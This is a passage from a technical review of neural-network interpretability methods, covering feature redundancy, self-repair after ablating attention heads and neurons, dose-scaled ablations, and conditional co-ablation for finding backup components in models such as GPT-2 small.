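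Much smaller subsets distinguish the two codes. With ten neurons, about 18% of the copied features survive intact and the rest disappear. All the spread-out features survive, but each becomes noisy, with a signal only about three times the interference. When discarding neurons lowered accuracy in the real image networks, a few classes accounted for most of the drop. The subset may have missed every copy of certain features, or those classes may have been harder from the start. Drawing new subsets could distinguish these explanations, because missing copies should lower accuracy on different classes each time.

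Random neurons also did clearly better than an equal number of random mixtures of all the neurons. If the layer's code were spread in random patterns, there would be no difference. If the layer held exact copies of each feature, the mixtures would do better, because every mixture draws on all the neurons and so misses no feature. The layer is therefore unlikely to be a pure example of either code.

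### What dropout does to compression

Dropout switches off a random fraction of the neurons at each training step, which penalises dependence on any single neuron. This encourages both spare copies of a feature and spreading a feature over many neurons. When half the neurons are switched off, a feature on one neuron disappears half the time, while a feature spread over 1,000 neurons always keeps about half of its reading.

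Either way, the layer can carry less information. Marshall and Kirchner calculate that with error correction, layers with a dropout rate q can reliably transmit about 1 − q of their original capacity. Without it, each layer loses a fraction q of what remains, leaving (1 − q)^L after L layers. At a 20% dropout rate, five layers would keep 80% of the capacity with error correction and 33% without it.

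Dropout should therefore reduce compression, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that it does. The researchers trained small networks on three parity problems, each of which was to determine whether the number of ones among four bits is odd. As the dropout rate rose, the effective number of features fell steadily, by up to 50%, and it fell most sharply in narrow networks. The researchers argue that redundant encoding uses up capacity, so the network drops its less important features. But accuracy also fell, so the effective number of features may have fallen because the networks learned less of the task. Comparing networks with equal accuracy would help rule this out.

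The redundancy tests give mixed support for this explanation. Marshall and Kirchner found that higher dropout generally made the eigenvalues decay faster, as the explanation predicts. But *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* found that varying ResNet50's dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.8 hardly changed its random-subset score. The layer tested is wide and scored highly on some tasks without dropout, so it may already have had spare capacity. Dropout probably reduces compression mainly where neurons are scarce.

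### Counting errors and controls

Dictionary size can change the feature count. In networks with 64 hidden neurons, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* varied the dictionary from half to 16 times the width of the layer. With the penalty λ at 0.1 or 1, the effective number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With λ at 0.01 it kept rising, and with λ at 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether. The control is to repeat the count over a range of dictionary sizes and penalties, and use it only where it levels off.

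A dictionary's nominal size can also overstate its effective size, because some latents never activate. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that identical autoencoders had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts molecular structures. The cause was a large constant offset in the activations, which kept many latents off from the start of training. Subtracting the average activation before training prevents this, and reporting the number of live latents shows the dictionary's effective size.

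An autoencoder can also split one feature into several latents. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on artificial data with two features in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalties, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best possible dictionary of two. If those 1,000 latents had similar shares, ψ would be close to 10, although the true number of features per dimension is 0.02. Training for longer won't fix this, because the wrong dictionary can have the lower loss.

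Merging latents that have similar directions or are always active together catches some of these splits but would miss others. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found one two-valued property, the order of two names in a sentence, spread over at least ten latents that were active on mostly separate sets of prompts. A better check for such cases ablates each latent's direction on the prompts where it is active and compares the effects. If the effects don't differ, the latents should count as one feature.

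The whole procedure also needs a control with known structure. One option is to run it on artificial activations with a known number of features and the same width and covariance as the real layer. Another is to keep the dictionary directions at their random starting values and train the rest of the autoencoder. Shi and colleagues report that such an autoencoder scored 0.87 on a standard test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. If the partly trained and fully trained autoencoders also gave similar values of F, then F would be weak evidence about the features the network had learned.

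Activations can occupy few dimensions because the inputs are simple. The eigenvalues of natural images decay with an exponent of about −1, so a similar exponent in the first layers of an image network may come from the images. To control for this, researchers can measure the inputs in the same way and compare several parts of the network on the same data.

In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) made the second comparison in Llama-3.1-8B. The effective rank, calculated from singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues, up to a constant), was about 60% of the available dimensions for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Simple text would have lowered the effective rank of all three, so it can't explain the gap. The researchers traced much of the gap to the weights that combine the outputs of the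 attention heads.

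## Allowing for self-repair when reading an ablation

Self-repair, the partial recovery of an output after an ablation, makes the ablated component's contribution look smaller than it was. The recovery can come from a second copy of whatever the component supplied, but it can also come from another component that had been cancelling part of its output and no longer does, or from the normalisation step, which rescales what is left of the residual stream.

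### Name movers, backups and negative heads

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), the name-completion task that Gong and colleagues later used. Given "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", the model should continue with "John", the indirect object. Researchers usually measure success by the logit difference between the two names.

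Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit that does this. Its last stage consists mainly of three attention heads called name movers, which attend to "John" and raise its logit. Two negative heads attend to the same name and lower its logit, but not enough to change the answer. When someone ablates the name movers, backup heads start copying "John" and contribute much more than before.

McGrath and colleagues then found the same behaviour on a larger scale in 2023. When they ablated whole layers of Chinchilla, a language model with seven billion weights, on prompts about facts, other layers compensated. They called this the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLP layers partly cancel what earlier layers write, and that they cancel less when the earlier layer is ablated.

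*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of the negative heads does. After "All's fair in love and", early parts of GPT-2 small predict "love" again because the word has already appeared. Head 7 in layer 10 detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. The head is therefore useful, even though on IOI it lowers the logit of the right answer.

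Copy suppression leads directly to self-repair. Without the name movers, the model predicts "John" less strongly, so the negative heads attend to "John" less and suppress it less. Part of the lost logit difference comes back even though no other head has taken over the copying. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head added to the logit difference before and after ablating the name movers. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change.

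The backup heads respond in the opposite way, attending less to a name while the name movers are predicting it and more once the name movers are ablated. When the researchers removed only the part of the name movers' output that points towards the token "John", most backup heads hardly changed, so they must respond to something else in that output.

The backup heads look like a second copy of the ability. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that they also copy names on other kinds of text with nothing ablated. On IOI prompts, they start copying when they receive the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally read, so the information they need is already there before the name movers act.

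### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda wanted to know whether self-repair also happens outside such narrow tasks. Their measure starts from a head's direct effect, which is what the head's output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through any later component. They then define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit. Resample ablation usually brings that effect close to zero, a change of about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is about −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

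One study resampled each attention head of Pythia-1B, a small language model, over a million tokens of its training data, and repeated the test on several other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where their direct effect was largest. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablation still identified the most important heads even though it understated their effects. The amount of repair also varied widely from token to token. For some heads, the direct effect barely predicted how far the logit would fall. On some tokens the repair was larger than the original effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

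Some of this recovery needs no later component at all. The final normalisation divides the stream by a scale S that is proportional to its length. If an ablation changes the scale to S′, and nothing else responds, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

A head that helps to predict a token usually writes in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream and makes S/S′ greater than 1. Suppose the original logit is 15 and the same head has a direct effect of 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02 after the head is removed, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21, almost exactly as much as in the earlier example, even though no component has changed what it does.

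Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, again on the tokens where the head mattered most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models, they estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, after limiting the figure for each token to between 0 and 100%. But elsewhere they give 30% as a share of the self-repair. If normalisation restored 0.15 in the example above, that would be 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair. They consider the estimate rough, and the safest reading is that the effect is too large to ignore.

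The other mechanism Rushing and Nanda found is anti-erasure. If an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the early one also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. McGrath and colleagues had seen this in whole MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda traced much of it to a few neurons at a time. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of one ablated head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. In Pythia-160M, most such neurons lowered the correct logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards.

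Different neurons contribute to self-repair on different prompts. No neuron in the last layer of Pythia-160M was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly, but their changes mostly cancelled out. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

### Every ablation as a dose

An ablation replaces a component's value once, so it can't show how later components would have responded to a smaller or larger change. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the size of the change in steps. They asked four instruction-tuned language models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether simple factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which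 they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong answers.

To place any intervention on a common scale, let m be the midpoint between a core neuron's values on the two partner statements, and let Δ be its value on the partner minus its value on the current statement. Setting the neuron to v then amounts to a dose of

dose = 2(m − v) / Δ.

At a dose of +1, the neuron keeps its normal value. At 0, it is set to the midpoint and no longer distinguishes the two statements. At −1, it takes the partner's value, which reverses its signal.

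On this scale, the usual ablations apply doses that researchers did not deliberately choose. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Zero ablation is then a dose of −2 for the true statement and +2 for the false one. It pushes both statements further towards "false" than either natural value would, rather than removing the signal.

Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average if the reference data contain as many true statements as false ones, but the dose can be far from 0 for individual pairs. If the dataset mean is 4 and the neuron's value is 5.2 on the true statement and 4.8 on the false one, setting the neuron to 4 gives the true statement a dose of −5. The largest mean-ablation dose in the real data had a magnitude of 5.1. Resample ablation from a balanced set of statements gives a dose near +1 if the donor is of the same kind and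 near −1 if it is not, so about half the time it changes very little.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how other components responded. They chose directions whose output most strongly raises or lowers words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake", using only the weights. The core could influence 81 of these. They set the core to a given dose, replaced one direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core had the mirror-image dose, and recorded how much margin was lost. This loss is the direction's contribution, E, which is positive if the direction supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it. Between doses of −1 and +1, E roughly follows a straight line:

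E(dose) = own + gain × dose.

The own term is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral, and it can differ between true and false statements. The gain is how strongly the direction depends on the core. If the gain is positive, the direction passes on the core's signal, and the paper calls it a relay. A counterweight is a direction with a negative gain, which counteracts the signal.

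One neuron in layer 31 of Mistral is a clear counterweight. On true statements, its own term and its gain are both about −0.40. The line therefore predicts contributions of −0.80 in the intact model, −0.40 with the core neutral and 0 with the core reversed. The measured values at the two ends were −0.77 and +0.02. An experimenter who ablated the core and compared only the neuron's contributions before and after might have mistaken the loss of a negative contribution for active compensation.

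Of the 81 directions, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a gain reliably different from zero. The researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. At these new doses, the lines explained between 65% of the variance (in Mistral) and 91% (in Llama). Slightly curved lines fitted better still, so the response is smooth and nearly straight. Beyond a dose of −1, where the core takes values it would never have on these statements, most responses levelled off.

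The size of the gain also appears to be a property of the trained network. Directions whose input weights line up more closely with the core's output tended to have larger gains, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The weights did not indicate whether a direction was a relay or a counterweight. The base models, before instruction tuning, showed the same responses.

Ahmad and colleagues checked whether normalisation could explain these results. For the three directions they audited, it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change, and in half the cases it would have changed the contribution in the wrong direction. This is compatible with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda found, because deleting a head usually shortens the stream, whereas giving the core a value from the opposite statement removes nothing from the stream and need not shorten it. Ahmad and colleagues warn that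 their audit does not carry over to deletion.

They also applied the method to IOI, using two of the name movers as the core and swapping the two names to make each pair. Of the ten later heads they could test, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. These included five backup heads and the copy-suppression head, whose gain of −0.89 was seven times as large as the next largest. Two of the other three heads hardly responded. The remaining one, the second negative head, had a curved response that became a straight line once they also controlled the copy-suppression head. It had been responding to the name movers largely through that head.

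The law may also explain part of the noise that Rushing and Nanda reported, since a random donor gives a different dose each time. But Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has one explanation, a gain already present in the intact model. Their evidence is too narrow to establish this, since they studied only one kind of judgement, read from a single token, and one small circuit. They also chose directions with recognisable words, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold elsewhere. In Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, the directions restored only 6% to 11% of the margin that the intervention had erased. As they acknowledge, a component that is inactive in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation would not fit the law, and their experiments don't rule out such a component.

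### Telling a second copy from a lapsed opponent

Suppose a core component adds 1 to the margin, but ablating it lowers the margin by only 0.3. A spare component might have started contributing the other 0.7, an opposing component that had been subtracting 0.7 might have stopped, or the normalisation might have scaled up the rest of the stream enough to make up the difference. The table gives the damage that further experiments would show in each case.

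| Cause of the self-repair | Second component's contribution, before and after | Damage from ablating the core | Damage from ablating the second component | Damage from ablating both | Damage from ablating the core with normalisation frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spare copy switches on | 0, then +0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| An opponent lapses | −0.7, then 0 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Normalisation rescales the stream | No second component | 0.3 | – | – | 1.0 |

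The first thing to try is freezing the normalisation scale at its original value, which removes the third possibility. Rushing and Nanda recommend this and advise against zero ablation, which changes the norm of the residual stream the most.

The other two causes are harder to separate. In both, the interaction between the core and the second component is +0.7 (1.0 − 0.3 − 0 for the spare, and 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.7 for the opponent). The large positive interaction that Gong and colleagues found among IOI heads therefore doesn't by itself show that the heads are spare copies. Holding the second component at its original value doesn't separate the two causes either, because ablating the core then does the full damage of 1 in both cases.

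We can tell a spare from an opponent by measuring the damage from ablating the second component on its own, once in the intact model and once after the core is gone. Removing a spare does no damage in the intact model but does 0.7 once the core is missing. Removing an opponent improves the intact model's output and makes no difference once the core is missing. A systematic search for backups needs both measurements for every candidate.

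The dose also affects whether a component looks like a backup. At a dose of −1, the core pushes toward the wrong answer, so a component that always counteracts the core will look helpful. One example is a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma that raises the logit of "wrong". Its contribution on true statements was −1.42 in the intact model and +0.47 at a dose of −1, but the fitted line puts it at −0.33 with the core neutral. The neuron still pushed slightly against the right answer when it had no core signal to counteract, so it was not a second copy.

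At a dose of 0, the core has the same value on both statements, so anything a direction still contributes must come from information that reached it by another route. A positive contribution at this dose is good evidence of redundancy. One possible example is an attention direction in layer 22 of Mistral, whose fitted contribution is +0.22 in the intact model and +0.30 with the core neutral, although the line fits it only loosely. This direction is a counterweight according to its gain, but it also supports the right answer independently of the core.

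A head with a negative gain can still be a spare copy. The IOI backup heads have negative gains and respond gradually, and Ahmad and colleagues describe their apparent backup as the release of an existing coupling. That may be the right mechanism, but these heads still copy the correct name when the name movers do not, so responding gradually doesn't make them less redundant.

The strongest evidence of redundancy in the true-or-false experiments comes from reversing the signal in the core, and it has little to do with self-repair. With the signal reversed, the average margin fell by more than half in all four models but still favoured the right answer, so other parts of the network must have held enough information about the verdict to outweigh the core.

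### Comparing an ablation with random changes of the same size

An ablation may also do little damage for reasons unrelated to compensation. It shifts the stream by some distance at some point in the network, and at some points the network may tolerate almost any shift of that size. Kousar and Zia (2026) controlled for this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process image patches in sequence. For each block, they calculated how mean ablation changes its output, shuffled that change at random across the output's coordinates, and applied the shuffled version instead. The shuffled change has the same size and enters at the same place, but has no particular relation to what the block computed.

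In the smallest model, with 12 such blocks, mean ablation of one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average over 50,000 images. The shuffled changes did almost the same damage, lowering accuracy by an average of 0.016 points more. The first attention block in the model's third stage looked the most important, because ablating it lowered accuracy by 1.13 points. But shuffled changes at the same place lowered it by 1.29, so the block's high rank reflects how sensitive that position is more than what the block contributes.

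The control does detect content where ablation removes something specific. In DeiT-Small, an image transformer without Mamba blocks, real ablation was up to 4.2 points worse than the shuffled version in a single layer. In Swin-T, another attention-only model, the largest gap was 1 point. Part of the contrast with MambaVision arises because ablating its blocks does so little damage that content can account for only a small effect. Relative to the size of the damage, the effect of content on accuracy was 0.20 in the smallest MambaVision model, close to Swin-T's 0.24 and far below DeiT-Small's 0.91.

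Shuffling can put large values into coordinates that are normally small, which is probably why it did 10.1 points of damage in DeiT-Small's first layer when the real ablation did 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second version that keeps each coordinate's size but flips signs at random, and in MambaVision it gave nearly the same results. A single shuffle is also not enough, since in the first block of Swin-T one gave a content effect of 1.65 points, while the average over ten was 0.32.

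The same control changes how to interpret the removal of several components together. Ablating all six attention blocks of the smallest MambaVision model caused a 20.6-point drop, seven times the sum of the drops from ablating each block alone. This excess does not prove that the blocks back each other up, because six shuffled changes also did more damage together than separately. They did 2.5 times as much when the researchers shuffled the blocks in each stage in the same way, which kept similar changes pointing in similar directions. The blocks' content therefore explains much of the excess, but not all of it.

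For pairs of blocks, the control removed most of the apparent effect. Kousar and Zia tested the four pairs of attention blocks with the strongest interactions. In three pairs, shuffled changes with the same alignment did nearly as much extra damage as the real ablations. In the fourth, the first two attention blocks of the third stage, the interaction was clearly larger than in the control, by 0.84 points.

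## Ablating components together to find backups

A backup has a visible effect only when the right components are missing, so finding one requires ablating components together. There are far too many combinations to test. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. Gong and colleagues avoid most of this work with a method they call conditional co-ablation. They ablate a chosen set of components, the primary set, and look for other components whose effect grows as a result.

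### Why a backup can look irrelevant in the intact model

The earlier example with a third, unconnected neuron showed that a dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component until something else is removed. Gong and colleagues prove the point with a similar network. A primary path supplies a signal q, which is 1 while the path is in place and 0 once someone removes it. Two other components have activations b and n, both equal to 1. The network's logits are

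logits = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w,

where w is a fixed change in the logits, such as a boost to the right answer. The activation n does not appear in the formula at all.

When q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. The two components therefore have the same activation, the same gradient (the slope of the output with respect to the activation) and the same ablation effect, so any score calculated from these is the same for both. When q is 0, the bracket equals b, so only zeroing b removes w from the logits.

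The proof covers only scores computed for each component by itself. It doesn't cover methods that compare components or use information from the weights, and both kinds are useful in practice.

### Conditional co-ablation step by step

The method needs a set of prompts and a primary set, but no right answers.

1. Ablate each candidate alone and record how the logits change.
2. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits, which become the baseline.
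3. Ablate each candidate again with the primary set still missing, and record the change from the new baseline.
4. Subtract the size of the candidate's first change from the size of its second, and rank the candidates by this growth.

Gong and colleagues measure the size of a change as

size = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²,

where vᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gave that token, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's probabilities alone, and it leaves this measure alone too.

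Checking whether a head's effect grows in size also distinguishes a spare copy from an opponent that has stopped opposing, which the interaction cannot do. In the earlier table, the spare's effect grows from 0 to 0.7, while the opponent's shrinks in size from 0.7 to 0. A score based on the change in each head's direct contribution to the margin doesn't separate them, because it rises by 0.7 in both cases. When Gong and colleagues tried that score on GPT-2 small, its top eight heads repeatedly included head 7 in layer 10, the copy-suppression head.

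### How one subtraction covers every order of interaction

Suppose the primary set contains two heads, s and t, and the candidate is u. Let D be the change in the logits from an ablation and I an interaction. The change from ablating all three heads splits into single effects, pairwise interactions and a three-way remainder:

D(s,t,u) = D(s) + D(t) + D(u) + I(s,t) + I(s,u) + I(t,u) + I(s,t,u).

Ablating only the primary set gives D(s,t) = D(s) + D(t) + I(s,t). Subtracting this from the first line cancels every term without u in it, which leaves u's effect once the primary set is gone:

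D(u) + I(s,u) + I(t,u) + I(s,t,u).

Subtracting D(u), the candidate's effect in the intact model, leaves the sum of all interactions linking u to the removed heads. This holds for a primary set of any size.

The method requires two ablations per candidate plus one for the primary set. With three primary heads and 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, that makes 283. Measuring only the pairwise interactions would take 567 ablations, and measuring every term separately would take 1,135, a number that roughly doubles with each extra primary head.

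The method gives only the sum of the interactions, so interactions of opposite sign can cancel. It also leaves out interactions among the candidates. In the earlier example of three neurons that all hold the same sign, removing any two does no damage. If the primary set is one of these neurons, ablating it does not increase the effect of either of the others on accuracy, so the search would miss both.

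### Recovering the backups in GPT-2 small

The name-completion circuit is a good test because other researchers had already identified its backup heads. Ablating the three name movers reduces the 2.57 margin by only 0.28. Ablating them together with the eight documented backups reduces it by 1.30, although the effects of ablating the eleven heads separately add up to only 0.67.

Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, while the best method using only the intact model, which was based on gradients, scored 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the name movers were removed, without subtracting each head's effect in the intact model, scored 0.758. Doing the subtraction with gradients instead of ablations scored 0.938, so comparing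 the two states matters more than how each effect is estimated.

Despite an AUC of 0.941, only four of the top eight heads were documented backups, and the top 20 included about six. The other high-ranking heads could be false positives or undocumented backups.

To check whether the top eight heads were compensating, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze those eight at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the documented backups and an average of 0.27 when they froze random heads. But freezing the eight heads ranked highest by the best intact-state score lowered the margin by 1.36, though none of them was a documented backup. Freezing a head that opposes the correct answer also prevents recovery, so a large fall does not show that a head is a spare copy.

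The results depend heavily on the choice of primary set. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the output. With these as the primary set, the AUC for the same eight backups averaged about 0.40, so the method was not simply finding heads that respond to any disturbance of that size. Adding unrelated heads to the correct set also lowered the AUC, to 0.74 with four of them. Leaving out name movers did little harm, since one of the three was enough for an AUC of 0.94.

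Normalisation and layer position also seem unlikely to explain the result. Freezing the normalisation scale raised the AUC to 0.983. All the documented backups are in the last three layers, but the method still scored 0.909 when it ranked only heads from those layers.

The labels are a weaker part of the evidence, because researchers originally found the backups by ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set of five heads, using only behaviour in the intact model. These heads attended to the right name and could copy it, but contributed little to the answer. The method scored 0.983 on this set, while ranking by single ablations scored 0.444.

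The real backups are partly active even when the name movers are intact. When the researchers scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter, the average damage from ablating one backup rose almost evenly, from 0.047 with the name movers intact to 0.104 with them gone. This finding fits the smooth response to dose that Ahmad and colleagues found in this circuit. It also helps explain why ranking heads in the intact model by how closely their activity rose and fell with that of the name movers scored well, at 0.93. However, ablating the top eight heads from that ranking reproduced the effect of ablating the documented backups less closely than ablating the top eight from conditional co-ablation did.

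### Other models and the need for a primary set

No other model has documented backups to recover, so the evidence from other models is less direct. Gong and colleagues studied eight models from six families, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and used the four strongest induction heads in each as the primary set. Induction heads continue a repeated sequence by copying whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. They ablated these four heads along with the ten highest-ranked other heads and measured how much worse the model became at predicting repeated text.

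Ablating the four heads with the ten chosen by conditional co-ablation did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as ablating them with ten random heads, so the method beat chance in every model. But in three of the eight models, choosing the ten heads by their single-ablation effects did more damage. In GPT-Neo-1.3B, for example, that simpler ranking scored 8.8 and conditional co-ablation scored 4.6. The test measures total damage, so heads that were important from the start raise the score, as do heads that became important after the four were ablated. It therefore shows that the chosen heads matter for copying, but not that they are backups.

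In a separate test on four kinds of head, the researchers compared each head's growth with how much recovery was lost when they froze it. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. So the evidence for the method is strong in one circuit but weak for predicting repair in general.

The main limitation of this method is that the analyst must supply the primary set. Earlier work had already identified the name movers. But if several components back each other up so well that none has an effect alone, ablating them one at a time gives the analyst no reason to choose any of them.

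### A search that found no compact backup

A researcher can also look for a whole backup circuit by removing the known circuit and running the search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) did this for animacy, the distinction between things that can act and things that can't. A model should predict a word like "engineer" after "The bridge was inspected by the", and a word like "storm" after "The bridge was flooded by the".

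They ranked the connections between components in four language models by estimated importance. To test a set of connections, they gave it the values from the first kind of sentence while the rest of the network processed the second kind. Faithfulness is the share of the difference between the two outputs that this restores. Circuits with about 2% to 13% of the connections reached at least 85% faithfulness.

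When the researchers replaced only the 20 most important connections in each model with values from the opposite sentence, faithfulness fell to between 1% and 6%. No other set of 20 that they tried brought it below 58%. They then removed either the whole circuit or only the top 20 connections and searched for a new circuit. The best one they found reached less than 0.05% faithfulness without the original circuit, and at most 6% without the top 20.

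This is good evidence against a compact backup that works independently of the removed connections. It is weaker evidence against redundancy later in the network. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the most important, and any later backup that depended on it would have lost its input too. The removed connections also carried values from the opposite sentence, so a backup had to overcome a signal for the wrong answer as well as replace the missing one. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that a backup could be spread over a much larger set of connections, or appear only with different data or a different measure.

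### Ablating groups chosen from the weights

Another option is to choose the group before looking at any behaviour. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) scored every pair of attention heads by how well the directions one head writes to line up with those the other reads from, then grouped strongly linked heads into communities. One community in GPT-2 small contained 30 heads, including all five induction heads.

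Wang tested the model on 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better it predicted the copy than the original. Setting the 30 heads to their average outputs removed 94.7% of this improvement. Ablating only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, and ablating random groups with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%.

Wang describes the other 25 heads as almost inert individually and concludes that they carry redundant machinery. They may, but the group result alone does not establish this, since the 25 could also contribute separately or supply the induction heads with their input. Ablating the 25 without the five would help distinguish these explanations. The damage should be about 34% (the difference between 94.7% and 60.8%) if the two groups contribute separately, much less if the 25 are backups, and more if the induction heads depend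 on them.

### Substitutes that need outside help

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, measure whether one head could replace another if someone adjusted it. They delete head i, multiply the output of head j by whatever factor brings the network's output closest to the original, and calculate

substitutability = 1 − (remaining change in the output) / (change from deleting i alone).

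A value of 0.6 means that rescaling head j undid 60% of the change. In an image transformer, choosing the best substitute and factor for each image recovered 37% on average. Other ways of choosing the substitute, including at random, recovered 20% to 26% with the same choice of factors, so much of the recovery did not depend on finding the best substitute. Heads with similar outputs or attention patterns were no more likely to be good substitutes.

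Substitutability is a different property from backup. Conditional co-ablation measures how the network responds on its own when a component is removed, whereas substitutability allows the experimenter to turn up a head that the network would not have turned up itself. The substitutability measure also skips any head whose deletion has a negligible effect, so it can't detect two heads that fully compensate for each other.

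A head that can replace one deleted head may not be enough when several are deleted, because two of them may need the same replacement. Chen and colleagues therefore tested every way of keeping three, six or nine heads in the last 12-head layer of an image model. Keeping the best set of six changed the output by a KL divergence of 0.013, compared with 0.051 for keeping the six heads with the highest importance scores. Importance scores for single heads were therefore a poor guide to which group would best preserve the output.

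### Two opposite uses of the word "redundancy"

To find backups, researchers look for joint damage larger than the sum of the separate damages, but others use "redundancy" to describe joint damage smaller than that sum. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) ablated a group of attention heads and a group of MLP neurons in AlphaMed-8B, a language model trained on medical questions. The separate effects were 5.56 and 2.07, which add up to 7.63, but the joint effect was 5.82. They call the shortfall redundancy but caution that it comes from a single measurement.

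When ablating two components together does more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone, keeping either component is enough to prevent much of the harm, as a backup does. If the joint damage is less than that sum, losing either component is enough to cause much of the harm.

A shortfall can arise in several ways without any spare copy:

- **Overlapping damage.** Two components may supply different things that a computation needs, as in the exclusive-or example, so losing either one already ruins the result.
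- **Series dependence.** If one component feeds another, ablating the first already silences the second.
- **Ceilings.** If accuracy is 80% and chance is 50%, two ablations that each cost 20 points can't cost 40 together.

In AlphaMed-8B, ablating the neurons caused 2.07 of damage in the intact model but only 0.27 more after the heads were also ablated. We would expect this if the neurons depended on the heads, although other kinds of overlap could produce the same numbers.

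*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* reports that the joint effect of removing features was 0.74 of the sum of their separate effects for pairs and 0.59 for triples, and concludes that redundancy deepens as more features are removed. But each triple contained features from layers 0, 5 and 11, and the effects were measured at layer 17, so some features may have acted through others. The study's measure, Cohen's d, is also a problem. It divides an average difference by its spread, and such ratios need not add up even when the effects do.

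Suppose each feature independently shifts a target by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across cells. If d uses the spread of these shifts, each feature alone has a d of 1. Ablating two features gives a shift of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so d is 1.41, or 0.71 of the sum of the individual values. With three features, d is 0.58 of the sum. These ratios are close to the reported ones, even though the features in this example are independent. The only triple that mixed features from different biological pathways had a ratio of 0.56, about the same as the triples of related features. This similarity is also hard to explain by shared information.

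An excess of joint damage over the separate total is better evidence of a backup, but it isn't proof either. An excess also appears when ablating one component makes another stop opposing the output, and Kousar and Zia found that shuffled changes to several blocks can do more damage together than separately. Whether joint damage exceeds the separate total can also depend on which components are grouped. Within GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, ablating the three name movers together did 0.28 of damage, slightly less than their separate total of 0.30. Ablating the eight backups together did 0.30, compared with a separate total of 0.37. The large excess appeared only when Gong and colleagues ablated both groups together, so testing either group alone would have shown no sign of backup.

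A report of a joint ablation should therefore give the intact value, the damage from ablating each component or group alone, and the joint damage, on the same scale. It should also include the lowest value the measure can reach, whether one component can feed another, and the sign convention for any interaction. Joint damage below the sum of the separate damages is best described as overlapping damage unless other evidence shows that the components hold the same information. "Backup" should be reserved for a component whose ablation does little damage alone and much more once the other is gone, as when the joint damage from ablating the eight heads rises from 0.30 to 1.02.

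## Patching in both directions to separate alternatives from joint requirements

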